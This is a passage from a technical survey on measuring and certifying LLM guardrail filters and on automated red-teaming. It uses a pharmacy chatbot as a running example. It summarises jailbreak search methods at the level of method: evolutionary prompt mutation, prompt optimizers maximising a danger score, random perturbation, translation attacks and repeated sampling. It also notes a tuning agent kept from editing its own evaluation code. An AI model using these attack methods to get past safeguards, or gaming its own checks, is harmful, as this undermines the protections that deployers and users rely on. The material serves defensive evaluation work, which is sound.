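This is a fivefold saving, and tenfold only if one ignores the retest of the finalists. Most of the saving comes from the shorter tests, not from Optuna. Trying all 48 settings on 30 prompts and retesting five finalists would take 2,190 evaluations, without the risk of skipping the best setting.

### Why the winner looks safer than it is

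With 50 prompts, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. When Abdulkadir used no safety instructions, 38% of malware requests succeeded with the strict filter and 44% with the mild one. This difference is almost certainly noise, because the strict filter can't block more than the mild one on the same answers, and the model wrote new answers for each setting. The difference is still enough for the strict filter without safety instructions to tie for the lowest malware success rate in the table.

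This is the problem described earlier, in which the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. Statisticians call it the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and $e$ the standard deviation of the measurement error. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, and the best of $K$ candidates is on average $\kappa_K$ of these standard deviations better than the mean. ($\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.) Only a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of this lead is real. The rest is luck, so the winner's score overstates its quality by

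$$\frac{e^2}{s^2+e^2}\cdot\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\;\kappa_K=\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K$$

Suppose the pharmacy compares 16 filter prompts whose true missed-attack rates average 10%, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If it tests each prompt on 100 attacks, the measurement error is about 3 points. The prompt with the lowest measured rate will typically have a measured rate of 4.4% and a true rate of 9.4%. With 1,600 attacks per prompt, those figures are typically 7.8% and 8.6%. Testing on more attacks therefore makes the winner's measured rate more accurate and selects a slightly better filter.

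The formula assumes normal distributions and a single round of selection on fresh test cases. Most optimizers reuse the same cases for many rounds, which can make the problem worse. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a prompt optimizer from the previous section, and compared the scores it used for selection with accuracy on 600 other questions. With only 16 validation questions, the apparent gain on a question-classification task was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2. On classifying bank customers' requests, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real one was 1.2. On school mathematics, the apparent gain was 6.2 points, but the new prompt was 0.9 points worse than the original.

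With 256 validation questions, the apparent and real gains differed by at most 3 points. But GEPA didn't find better prompts with the larger set, perhaps because the smaller one let it try many more candidates on the same budget. A small validation set can be good enough for searching, but the winning prompt's score on that set isn't a fair estimate of its quality.

Retesting on fresh cases corrects this selection bias. In Hu and Tang's experiments with models that rewrite their own instructions, testing the starting and final prompts on 64 new cases removed the average bias and took only a tenth of the search's budget. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so measuring a small improvement takes a few hundred cases. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends freezing a shortlist before evaluating it on new data. When no new data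 is available, statistical corrections are another option. The one in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) adapts to the amount of selection bias.

*MAS-Guard* is a good example of keeping tuning and test data separate. A coding agent tuned the prompts of three filters, which look for attacks in user messages, attacks in tool results, and tool calls that the user didn't intend. In each round, the agent read the scores and some of the mistakes, suggested a cause, edited the prompt and reran the evaluation. It kept the new prompt if the results met the objective, which was the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless inputs passed, with false alarms limited to 1%. The agent could not edit the evaluation code, so it couldn't raise its score by changing the test. Its 2,200 development cases came from different benchmarks than the final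 tests.

On those tests, the complete system reduced the success rate of attacks on agents running GPT-5.6-Terra from 27.1% to 4.8%, and the three filters alone reduced it to 7.8%. These figures don't show how much the tuning helped, because they don't include results for the same filters before tuning. The 1% limit on false alarms applies to the rate measured on the development cases, and the true rate could be higher.

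### From a test result to a guarantee

Suppose the pharmacy wants to be 90% confident that its filter misses at most 10% of attacks. Besides an unbiased estimate, it needs an upper bound on the true miss rate, calculated from attacks that it didn't use in the search.

If a filter misses each attack with probability $R$, the chance that it misses at most $k$ out of $m$ independent attacks is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{m}{i}R^i(1-R)^{m-i}$$

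This chance falls as $R$ rises. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of $R$ at which it has fallen to a chosen level $\beta$. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would have a probability below $\beta$. The bound is therefore too low in at most a fraction $\beta$ of cases. When the filter misses nothing, only the term $(1-R)^m$ is left, and setting it equal to $\beta$ gives

$$R_{\text{upper}}=1-\beta^{1/m}$$

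At 90% confidence ($\beta = 0.1$), 22 attacks with no misses give a bound of 9.9%, which is low enough to certify one filter at the 10% limit.

This works only if the pharmacy chose the filter before looking at those 22 attacks. If it tries 20 filters and picks one that missed nothing, it has 20 chances to be fooled. The usual correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the allowed error by the number of candidates, so each of the 20 bounds gets $\beta=0.1/20=0.005$. The chance that any of them is wrong is then at most $20\times 0.005=0.1$. The number of attacks needed, assuming no misses, is the smallest $m$ for which $(1-\alpha)^m\le\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the limit:

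| | Limit of 10% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One filter chosen in advance | 22 | 230 |
| Any of 20 candidates | 51 | 528 |

Twenty candidates need only 2.3 times as many attacks as one, because $m$ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A tighter limit requires many more attacks.

These are minimums, and a good filter can easily fail such a short test. A filter that truly misses 5% of attacks has only a 7% chance of catching all 51. To give that filter an 80% chance of being certified at the 10% limit, the pharmacy would need to test it on about 360 attacks, allowing up to 21 misses.

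The pharmacy can easily collect attacks from public datasets, but examples of its own chatbot's failures are harder to get. It needs at least 528 answers with wrong doses to certify an output filter at the 1% limit. If 2% of the chatbot's answers contain wrong doses, the pharmacy would have to collect about 26,400 answers to find that many. These would cost about $185 at the earlier rate of 0.7 cents per query, and a pharmacist would also have to identify the wrong ones.

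*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced the general method behind this procedure. The method tests, for each candidate, the hypothesis that its error rate is above the limit, and keeps the candidates for which the data rule this out. With high probability, every kept candidate meets the limit, so the deployer can choose any of them, even by comparing their benign pass rates on the same data. If no candidate passes, the method returns nothing.

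Thresholds need less data than prompts because they have a natural order. The pharmacy can start with the threshold that blocks the most, test it at the full $\beta=0.1$, and move on to more permissive thresholds until one fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this procedure needs no correction for the number of thresholds, as long as the order is fixed in advance and testing stops at the first failure.

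In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) applied the method to system prompts. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works through an API as long as the model doesn't change without the deployer's knowledge. They also extended it beyond average error rates. In one test, they compared 20 system prompts for an open chatbot on 3,500 user requests. They wanted 95% confidence that, with the chosen prompt, at least 92.5% of answers would have a toxicity score of 0.05 or lower.

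The prompt with the most helpful answers exceeded the limit on new requests, while the most helpful prompt among those that passed stayed within it. The first prompt told the chatbot to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second told it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. When a user asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the chatbot suggested a bomb with the first prompt and refused with the second. This difference would have been hard to predict from the wording of the prompts.

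### CPS: certifying a fixed pool of prompts

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses these bounds to choose the system prompt of a filter that replies only "block" or "allow". Many closed models no longer return log probabilities, so such a filter has no score on which to set a threshold. Prompts also have no natural order, so the more efficient procedure for thresholds can't be used.

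Their simpler method is CPS, for certified prompt search. It divides the labeled examples at random into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test, and then takes four steps:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training data and run GEPA on each, which gives 20 prompts.
2. Run each prompt on the malicious certification cases and calculate its Clopper–Pearson bound with $\beta=0.1/20$.
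3. Keep the prompts whose bound is at or below the limit.
4. Of these, choose the prompt with the highest pass rate on the benign certification cases, or return nothing if none is left.

The certification data must not influence which prompts are in the pool, so GEPA sees only the training examples. On the largest dataset, certification takes up to 36,000 queries (20 prompts on each of 1,800 cases). At GPT-6 Luna's prices, this would cost about $2.50 if each query has 700 input tokens and the model doesn't reason before it answers.

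Jawad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the chosen prompt's benign pass rate can fall below the best among the certified prompts. The bound is loose, at about 12 percentage points with 90% confidence on the largest dataset.

Their filter always gives the same reply to the same input because they set the temperature to zero, which GPT-6 Astra doesn't allow. They leave random replies to future work. For CPS, the bound should still hold if the filter judges each case once, because every attack still has a fixed overall chance of getting through. The certified rate would then average over both the attacks and the filter's randomness.

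### CRISP: searching with feedback from the held-out data

CPS can only certify prompts that are already in its pool. If all 20 miss too many attacks, the deployer gets nothing. The other method, CRISP (constrained risk-calibrated iterative system-prompt optimization), uses the certification results to guide the search. It begins with one simple prompt and makes up to two new ones in each of 20 rounds:

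- It takes the certified prompt with the highest benign pass rate on the training data. A language model sees up to three harmless inputs that this prompt wrongly blocked and three attacks that it correctly blocked, and rewrites the prompt to let the harmless ones through.
- It takes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks. The language model sees up to three of the missed attacks and three harmless inputs, and rewrites the prompt to block the attacks.

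Although all the examples come from the training data, the certification results determine which prompts the program rewrites. Over many rounds, the search could adapt to chance patterns in the certification data, which would invalidate the bounds. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes this risk and a way to limit it.

The obvious solution is to use new attacks for every check. To test up to 41 prompts at the 10% limit, each check would need at least 58 attacks without a miss, or 2,378 in total. CRISP instead uses a method called Guess-and-Check, which Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, developed for analysts who need to use the same data repeatedly. It reuses the held-out attacks but reveals very little about them:

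1. Calculate the upper bound from the training attacks. If it is above the limit, reject the prompt without using the held-out attacks.
2. Otherwise, calculate the bound from the held-out attacks. If the training bound is higher, return the training bound. The search learns only that the prompt passed this check.
3. If the training bound is not higher, it was too optimistic. Return the missed-attack rate on the held-out data, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a margin that covers both the rounding and the sampling error. Record a failure, which makes later checks stricter.
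4. If the margin is too small to keep the bound valid even with the finest rounding, end the search.

This is safe because each check can return only a pass or one of the few values on the grid. If the training data and the rewriter's random choices are fixed, one could write out in advance a tree of every prompt the search might produce. The held-out attacks only determine which branch the search follows. The prompts on the tree are therefore a fixed pool, although a very large one, and the Bonferroni idea applies again. Guess-and-Check divides the total allowed error of 0.1 among all possible histories of passes and failures.

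The first check has $\beta=0.037$, so a prompt needs at least 32 attacks without a miss to meet the 10% limit. After 40 passed checks, the next has $\beta=0.000022$ and needs at least 102. Every check can use the same held-out attacks, so 102 are enough for all 41 checks, compared with 2,378 if each check used new ones. The training set needs at least as many attacks as the held-out set, because the training bound must meet the limit too. Failed checks raise the requirement faster than passed ones because they reveal more about the held-out data.

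The search never uses the benign certification cases. At the end, CRISP runs all the certified prompts on these cases and returns the prompt with the highest pass rate.

### How well the certified filters worked

Jawad and colleagues tested both methods most thoroughly on prompt injection. The attacks in BIPIA, a public benchmark, are instructions hidden in text that a model might read for a user. The table shows results on 294 attacks and 303 harmless texts that no method had used before. ProTeGi and GEPA optimize average accuracy with no limit on missed attacks. PIGuard is a classifier trained to detect prompt injection. Each cell gives the missed-attack rate, then the benign pass rate.

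| Method | GPT-4o mini as the filter | GPT-5.4 mini as the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simple starting prompt | 60% / 90% | 38% / 93% |
| ProTeGi | 19% / 80% | 15% / 78% |
| GEPA | 33% / 90% | 40% / 95% |
| CPS, limit 10% | 6% / 84% | Nothing certified |
| CRISP, limit 10% | 2% / 58% | 1% / 78% |
| CPS, limit 20% | 12% / 86% | Nothing certified |
| CRISP, limit 20% | 11% / 86% | 14% / 85% |
| CPS, limit 30% | 25% / 88% | 17% / 86% |
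| CRISP, limit 30% | 20% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| PIGuard (separate model) | 15% / 86% | – |

Every certified prompt stayed within its limit. GEPA's result shows why average accuracy is the wrong objective for this job. With GPT-5.4 mini, GEPA raised the benign pass rate slightly but missed more attacks than the starting prompt.

CRISP with GPT-4o mini and a limit of 20% has the same benign pass rate as PIGuard and misses 11% of attacks, compared with 15% for PIGuard. With 294 attacks, this difference could easily be due to chance. Matching a specialized classifier with a general model and a well-chosen prompt is still useful, because the deployer can adapt the filter to a different policy by repeating the search, without training a model.

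Jawad and colleagues also used Deepset, a smaller collection of direct attacks in user messages. Across both datasets, both filter models and all three limits, CPS certified nothing in 4 of the 12 settings, while CRISP certified a prompt in all 12. Part of the reason is that Deepset left only 149 attacks for certification, so a CPS prompt could miss at most 5 of them (3.4%) and still meet the 10% limit. Neither filter model had such a prompt. On BIPIA, with 903 attacks, a prompt could miss about 7.4% and meet the same limit. The more likely problem there is the pool of prompts, since GEPA's search does not specifically favor prompts that miss few attacks.

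However, CRISP's adaptive search can produce a prompt that blocks more harmless texts. With GPT-4o mini and a 10% limit on missed attacks, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of harmless texts, while the CPS prompt blocked 16% with the same guarantee. CRISP's prompt missed only 2% of attacks, far below the limit. A deployer can reasonably try CPS first and use CRISP if no CPS prompt passes, but they would need separate certification data for CRISP or have to divide the allowed error between the two methods.

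CRISP doesn't seem to need many rounds. In a separate run on BIPIA with GPT-5.4 mini and a limit of 20%, the starting prompt wasn't certifiable, but the first rewrite was. The benign pass rate on the test data rose from 50% after one round to 83% after ten. Thirty more rounds produced 60 more prompts, but CRISP selected none of them.

One test split can't show that a guarantee holds 90% of the time, so Jawad and colleagues divided the BIPIA data in 50 different ways and ran CRISP on each. With the missed-attack rate limited to 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 runs, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on their test data. With a limit of 30%, it certified a prompt in all 50 runs, and all 50 stayed within the limit. The average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, about half of what the limits allowed. This suggests that the bounds are cautious and that CRISP passes fewer benign inputs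 than it could within the limits.

The benefits were smaller for output filters. For answers that reveal a confidential system prompt, CPS with a limit of 30% missed 21% of leaks and passed 78% of harmless answers. ProTeGi passed the same share and missed 15%, though without a guarantee. For answers that disclose personal information, CPS missed 15% and passed 97%, while MIPROv2 missed 13% and also passed 97%. Certification gives the deployer a justified upper limit on a filter's error rate, but it doesn't make the filter better than a well-optimized one.

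The limits in these experiments are also loose. A filter that misses one attack in ten is useful as one layer of protection, but few companies would rely on it alone. None of the experiments tried a 1% limit. With BIPIA's 903 certification attacks, CPS could have certified a prompt at that limit only if the prompt missed at most one attack.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate depends on the labels used to compute it. If the same classifier both filters and judges the answers, as in Abdulkadir's study, a certificate would limit only how often that classifier flags the final answers. *C-SafeGen* (2026) offers certified bounds of this kind, with risk defined by the guardrail model's own judgments. For the pharmacy, the labels would have to come from someone who knows the correct doses.

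The guarantee also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the certification cases. If a filter was certified on instructions hidden in English emails, the certificate doesn't cover instructions in German or in images. If attackers switch to a method that made up 1% of the certification attacks, the filter could miss nearly all of their attacks without contradicting the certificate. Updating the model behind the filter would also invalidate the certificate.

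Zollo and colleagues partly solved the problem for deployers who have examples of the new inputs but no scores for them. They train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and use it to select the old inputs that most resemble the new ones. They then calculate the bound from that selection, correcting for errors in the resemblance estimates. They tried this with 40,000 scored requests from ordinary conversations and about 39,000 unscored ones from people deliberately provoking a chatbot.

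The median toxicity on the provocative requests was 0.00083. A bound based only on ordinary requests was 0.00078, which is too low. The corrected bound was 0.01541, which is high enough but almost 19 times the true value. The correction also requires examples of the new inputs, so it can't protect against an attack that nobody has seen yet.

Attackers who adapt to the filter are the hardest case. The certificate covers only a single attempt, but an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once, as with the attempts to extract system prompts.

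Jawad and colleagues measured this with 30 attacks from the BIPIA test set, using GPT-4o mini as the filter. They tried up to 100 variants of each attack, made by scrambling letters, changing capitalization, adding harmless text and making similar changes. An attack counted as successful if the filter let any variant through. With MIPROv2's prompt, 80% of the attacks succeeded within 40 attempts, and with GEPA's, 80% succeeded within 100. With the CRISP prompt certified at 10%, at most 7% succeeded within 100 attempts.

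This result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak. Two of the 30 attacks succeeded (7%), which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 17% at 90% confidence. The variants came from a fixed list of tricks, whereas a real attacker could study which ones fail and write better ones. The CRISP prompt also blocked 42% of harmless texts, so some of its resistance probably comes from blocking so much text in general.

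## Searching for failures in red-teaming

Prompts and filters mostly address failures that the deployer already knows about. Red-teaming searches for new ones, such as a pharmacy's chatbot stating the wrong dose in response to a customer's message.

Finding a failure is much easier than preventing all of them. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the chatbot fails on message $x$. The tester needs only one message for which $p(x)$ is reasonably high, and a pharmacist can confirm the failure by reading one answer. A patch has to keep the average of $p(x)$ low over all the messages customers send. If some customers are hostile, it also has to keep $p(x)$ low on the worst message they can find, and reading one answer isn't enough to confirm that it does.

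Repeated attempts widen the gap, as they do for filters. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% success rate has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 independent attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish between red-teaming to show that a failure exists, which takes one genuine example, and red-teaming as measurement. An attack success rate is a measurement, and it means little unless we know which requests the tester used, how many times they tried each one and what counted as a success.

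### Bayesian red teaming

If failures are rare, random testing wastes most of its queries. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, used earlier results to choose the next tests. Their main target was BlenderBot-3B, an open chatbot that they treated as closed, and they looked for messages that led to offensive exchanges. The basic version has five steps:

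1. Collect a large pool of possible messages, from existing dialogues or from a language model.
2. Send a random sample to the chatbot and have a classifier score each exchange for offensiveness.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, the surrogate model, that predicts this score from a message's embedding.
4. Choose a batch of messages that the surrogate considers promising and that differ from the failures found so far.
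5. Send them, add the scores to the history and return to step 3.

Without the second condition in step 4, the search could find one failure and then spend its budget on paraphrases of it. The objective for a message $u$ is therefore

$$L(u)=R(u)-\lambda\,S(u)$$

where $R$ is the classifier's score, $S$ measures how much the wording of $u$ overlaps with the failures already found, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The program can compute $S$ exactly, so the surrogate only has to predict $R$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, message A has a predicted score of 0.6 and an overlap of 0.5, and message B has a predicted score of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.1. A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.45, so the search prefers B if both predictions are equally certain. The program also adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes, depending on how diverse the failures are.

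A second version also edits messages by replacing a few words, and uses another Gaussian process to predict each edit's effect. The table shows the share of 20,000 queries that produced a failure. The "most offensive first" rule sends the messages that the classifier rates as most offensive, without learning from the chatbot's replies.

| Message pool | Random | Most offensive first | Bayesian, selecting | Bayesian, editing |
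|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 70.8% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 41.3% |

On the Bloom pool, random testing found about 160 failures and the editing version found about 7,800. Random testing would have needed nearly a million queries to find that many. At the earlier rate of 0.7 cents per query, those queries would have cost about $6,800, compared with $140 for the editing version.

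The comparison with random testing is fair, since both methods had the same budget and classifier. But the simple rule did nearly as well as Bayesian selection on two of these pools and far better on the third. The rule requires running the classifier on the whole pool first, though this takes little compute compared with querying a large model. When Lee and colleagues gave the surrogate the same offensiveness ratings, Bayesian selection reached 52.5% on the OPT-66B pool and did better than the rule.

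The score can also mislead, because the classifier reads the user's message together with the reply, and a rude message could raise the score even if the reply is mild. Lee and colleagues ran a separate test that allowed only messages the classifier rated as harmless. In that test, on the Bloom pool, random testing found failures with 0.6% of queries, the simple rule with 3.1% and the editing version with 15.6%. Both methods still have a large advantage over random testing, so rude messages can't explain all of it.

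### Prompt optimizers with a danger score

In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) used ordinary prompt optimizers to search for harmful answers. They tested MIPROv2, GEPA and SIMBA in DSPy, an open-source framework for building programs around language models. The searches used 150 harmful questions from two public datasets. GPT-5.1 scored each answer from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (actively dangerous), and the optimizers looked for the system prompt with the highest average score.

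| Target model | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B (open) | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed) | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Among the closed models, only Claude had stronger safety to begin with, although Shamsi and colleagues conclude that they all did. Gemini had the highest starting score of all four models, and the search added little to it. Claude's average of 0.347 could mean that about a third of its answers were fully dangerous or that nearly all were borderline.

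These searches optimized the system prompt, which the deployer controls, so a customer of the pharmacy couldn't carry out this attack through the chat window. The results apply to someone who buys API access to misuse the model, or to a deployer who optimizes the prompt for a badly chosen score.

GPT-5.1 scored the answers both during the search and in the final evaluation, so the optimizers may have found prompts that score higher with this judge than they would with others. Shamsi and colleagues checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with the scores, but 25 answers are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%. They don't say whether the final scores come from new questions or from the 150 used in the search. They also don't test an equal number of randomly generated prompts for comparison, so we can't tell how much the feedback helped.

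### REPRO

*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) keeps a population of candidate prompts, which a small open model mutates and combines. The search concentrates on the types of changes that have worked before. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, scores the target's answers, and the search for each harmful request stops when the judge rates an answer as a success. *REPRO* succeeded on every request in its main tests of 36 models, including closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

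The median search took 24 queries, based on 211 searches on the only five models for which Alotaibi and Ahmed kept complete query logs. By default, the program tests a starting population of 24 candidates before it evolves anything, so more than half of the searches ended before any evolutionary search took place. The mean was much higher, at 161 queries, and the longest search took 5,589.

In most runs, up to 8 of the 24 starting candidates came from attacks that had worked on earlier requests. The library of possible changes also grew from one model to the next, so models tested later faced a better-prepared attacker. This is a sensible way to find failures, but its speed comes largely from stored knowledge.

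Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran a test without the stored attacks that gave each version of the system up to 100 rounds for each of 50 requests. On GPT-4o mini, the full system succeeded on all 50, and a version that picked its changes at random succeeded on 44. Removing the component that analyzes failed attempts made no difference. The evolutionary components probably help on hard requests, but with 50 requests and one run per version, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

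### How much the optimizer contributes

A high success rate may come from good starting prompts, many attempts, a lenient judge or a weak target. To show that the optimizer raised the success rate, a study would have to compare it with simpler methods using the same number of target queries, the same judge, and harmful behaviors that nobody used to develop the method or fill its library. One of the simpler methods should be the optimizer's starting population without the search.

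*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) tested 11 existing attack methods on 200 harmful requests, with the same judge and at most 100 target calls per request. Random perturbation of the request, which uses no attacker model, succeeded on an average of 81.3% of requests across five models. Only one of the seven methods that use a language model to guide the search did better than random perturbation. Eight fixed, handwritten templates together reached 90.7%.

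The ranking also depended on the number of calls. On Llama 3.1 8B, a guided method called TAP led random perturbation 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but trailed it 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. Guidance still helped on some targets. On GPT-4o, the only closed model in this comparison, TAP reached 85.0% and random perturbation reached 54.5%.

An attack may not even need to perturb the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier study of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts each, the best reached 88% on the same model. The two studies didn't use an identical judge, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Some of the requests, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, weren't harmful, so answering them isn't a failure.

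### Judge errors

Chouldechova and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of judge errors. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the judge recognizes a share $t$ of real successes, and it wrongly accepts a share $f$ of failed attacks, the expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha+f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose 1% of the pharmacy chatbot's answers contain a wrong dose, and a judge flags 90% of those and 5% of the correct answers. The measured error rate will be about 5.9%, and about 85% of the flagged answers will be correct. Two chatbots with the same true error rate can also get different measured rates if the judge makes more mistakes on one chatbot's writing style.

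A search makes a judge's false positives more of a problem because it stops at the first answer the judge labels harmful. If the judge mislabels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, a search that gets only harmless answers still has a 63% chance of reporting a false success within 100 attempts.

The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues attacked three open models by translating requests into less common languages. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted the attack as successful in 96.0% of cases, but a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing counted it as successful in 2.7%. They reviewed 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

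REPRO's own data suggest that its judge, Qwen3-8B, may be too lenient. Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 rejudge 365 answers and write that Qwen3-8B was stricter, but their table of counts implies the opposite. Qwen3-8B accepted 237 of the answers as successful attacks, and GPT-4 rejected 54 of those (23%). GPT-4 accepted only 6 that Qwen3-8B had rejected. The table's labels could be swapped, but about 70% of the sample was supposed to be successes according to Qwen3-8B, which is much closer to 237 than to the 128 that swapped labels would give. All the accepted attacks on two of the benchmarks also passed under those benchmarks' judging instructions, though the benchmarks' own judge models weren't used. The 100% figure therefore shows that REPRO can produce answers that its judge accepts, and the rate of genuine failures may be lower.

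*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most thorough check of automated safety judges against human labels, of which it collected 6,642. On a balanced selection of answers to attacks, four common judges were on average only slightly better than chance. People labeled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which are harder to classify, so the four judges may still be useful on ordinary answers. But the answers that a red-teaming search returns are also ones that an automated judge has flagged. Later stages of the attacks didn't consistently produce answers that people rated as more harmful.

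Random perturbation was especially prone to false alarms. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before correction for judge errors and the lowest afterward. He et al. also relied on an automated judge, so part of random perturbation's strong performance in their study may be an artifact of such errors.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because the judges often agreed on the same wrong label. It worked better to collect several flagged answers for each behavior instead of stopping at the first. If half of the flagged answers are real failures and the errors are independent, five flagged answers include at least one real failure 97% of the time, but someone still has to read them to find out which are real. For the pharmacy, a pharmacist should check every flagged failure before anyone changes the chatbot to fix it.

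### Duplicate failures

If a search finds 500 failures, they may be 500 different problems or the same problem worded 500 ways. The penalty in Bayesian red teaming only partly prevents such repeats, because it compares words and pairs of words. "How much ibuprofen for my toddler?" and "What dose of Nurofen can a two-year-old have?" share almost no words, but the chatbot may get both wrong for the same reason. The pharmacy should group failures by cause, such as a missing weight or a confused brand name, and count the groups.

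Success rates don't measure diversity. *OpenRT* (2026) compared many attack methods. One succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-5.2 but had a diversity score of only 0.17, while another scored above 0.70 but succeeded on 11.0%. The first is better for showing that a known weakness still exists, and the second is better for looking for new ones.

Rewarding variety also has drawbacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an attacker model got an extra reward for attacks unlike a set of reference attacks. In one experiment, its success rate fell slightly on the kinds of tests it had trained on but rose on unfamiliar ones. With some other settings, the extra reward made training collapse. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes measures that are more useful than the success rate alone,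 including the number of unique confirmed failures, the share of false alarms in an expert audit, and how often each failure recurs in repeated tests.

### What a failed search shows

A search may find no failures because it made too few calls or looked in the wrong place. In tests by He and colleagues on one of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, a method called Rainbow Teaming used all 20,000 of its calls and failed on all 200 requests. Another method succeeded on 97% of the same requests with the same limit. A tester who had tried only Rainbow Teaming might have concluded that the model was safe.

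A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing a request. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, Llama 2 refused or gave useless answers to all 50 harmful requests when each was sent once without an attack. When they sent each unchanged request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, the stricter language-model judge rated at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. Some of the answers were incoherent, so the true share may be lower, but a single attempt per request clearly missed many failures.

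Random testing can at least bound the failure rate. If the pharmacy draws 20,000 messages at random from real traffic and finds no wrong doses, the formula from the previous section gives a failure rate below about 0.012% with 90% confidence. At a million messages a month, that could still mean up to 115 wrong doses. An adaptive search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because its messages aren't a random sample of normal use. It is also weak evidence against hidden behaviors that appear only after a specific trigger.

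Finding an input that produces a failure also doesn't by itself show how often the failure happens, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out about red-teaming in general. The pharmacy would need both a targeted search to learn what can go wrong and a random sample to learn how often it does.

### Turning failures into test cases

The pharmacy can use confirmed failures to develop a patch and send them again after every change. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier version of this loop, "build it, break it, fix it" (2019), in which people looked for failures of a toxicity classifier and researchers retrained it on those failures. With a closed model, an outsider would revise the system prompt or a filter instead of retraining the model. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest storing successful attacks and replaying them on later versions of a system, as software developers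 do with old bugs.

If the pharmacy uses every known failure to write the patch, it can't tell whether the patch fixes the underlying problem or only the wordings it has seen. It should hold back some of the failures, and choose them by cause. Suppose a search finds 300 failures with 12 different causes. With a random split, nearly every cause will appear in both sets, so a patch that handles only those 12 causes will look excellent. That test is still useful, but it reveals little about new failures. If the pharmacy instead holds back all the failures from four of the causes, it can test whether the patch also works on problems that nobody had in mind when writing it.

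The pharmacy also has to rerun the old version on the same cases. Suppose it has 100 messages, each collected because it failed once, and the chatbot gives a wrong dose 20% of the time on each. If the pharmacy sends all 100 to the unchanged chatbot again, only about 20 will fail, so a patch that does nothing would appear to fix 80% of the failures. Sending every message several times to both versions avoids this error by letting the pharmacy compare their failure rates.

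The test set should also include harmless questions that resemble the failures, to catch needless refusals. Finally, the tester should run a new search on the patched chatbot with at least the original budget. The stored failures come from a search against the old version, and the new version may fail on messages that the old one handled correctly.

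## Whether external patches keep working

Suppose the pharmacy's new system prompt has passed its tests and gone live. The pharmacy controls the prompt's wording, but not the model, the API or most of the other text in a conversation. A change in any of those three can weaken the patch.

### Updates and retirements

A model name in an API can refer to one fixed version (a *pinned snapshot*, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07) or to whichever version the provider currently chooses (an *alias*). OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a new snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, though it recommends other models for production. A pharmacy that used the alias anyway would have had to retest its patch three times in under four months, and it could have compared versions only if it had stored test results from the old one.

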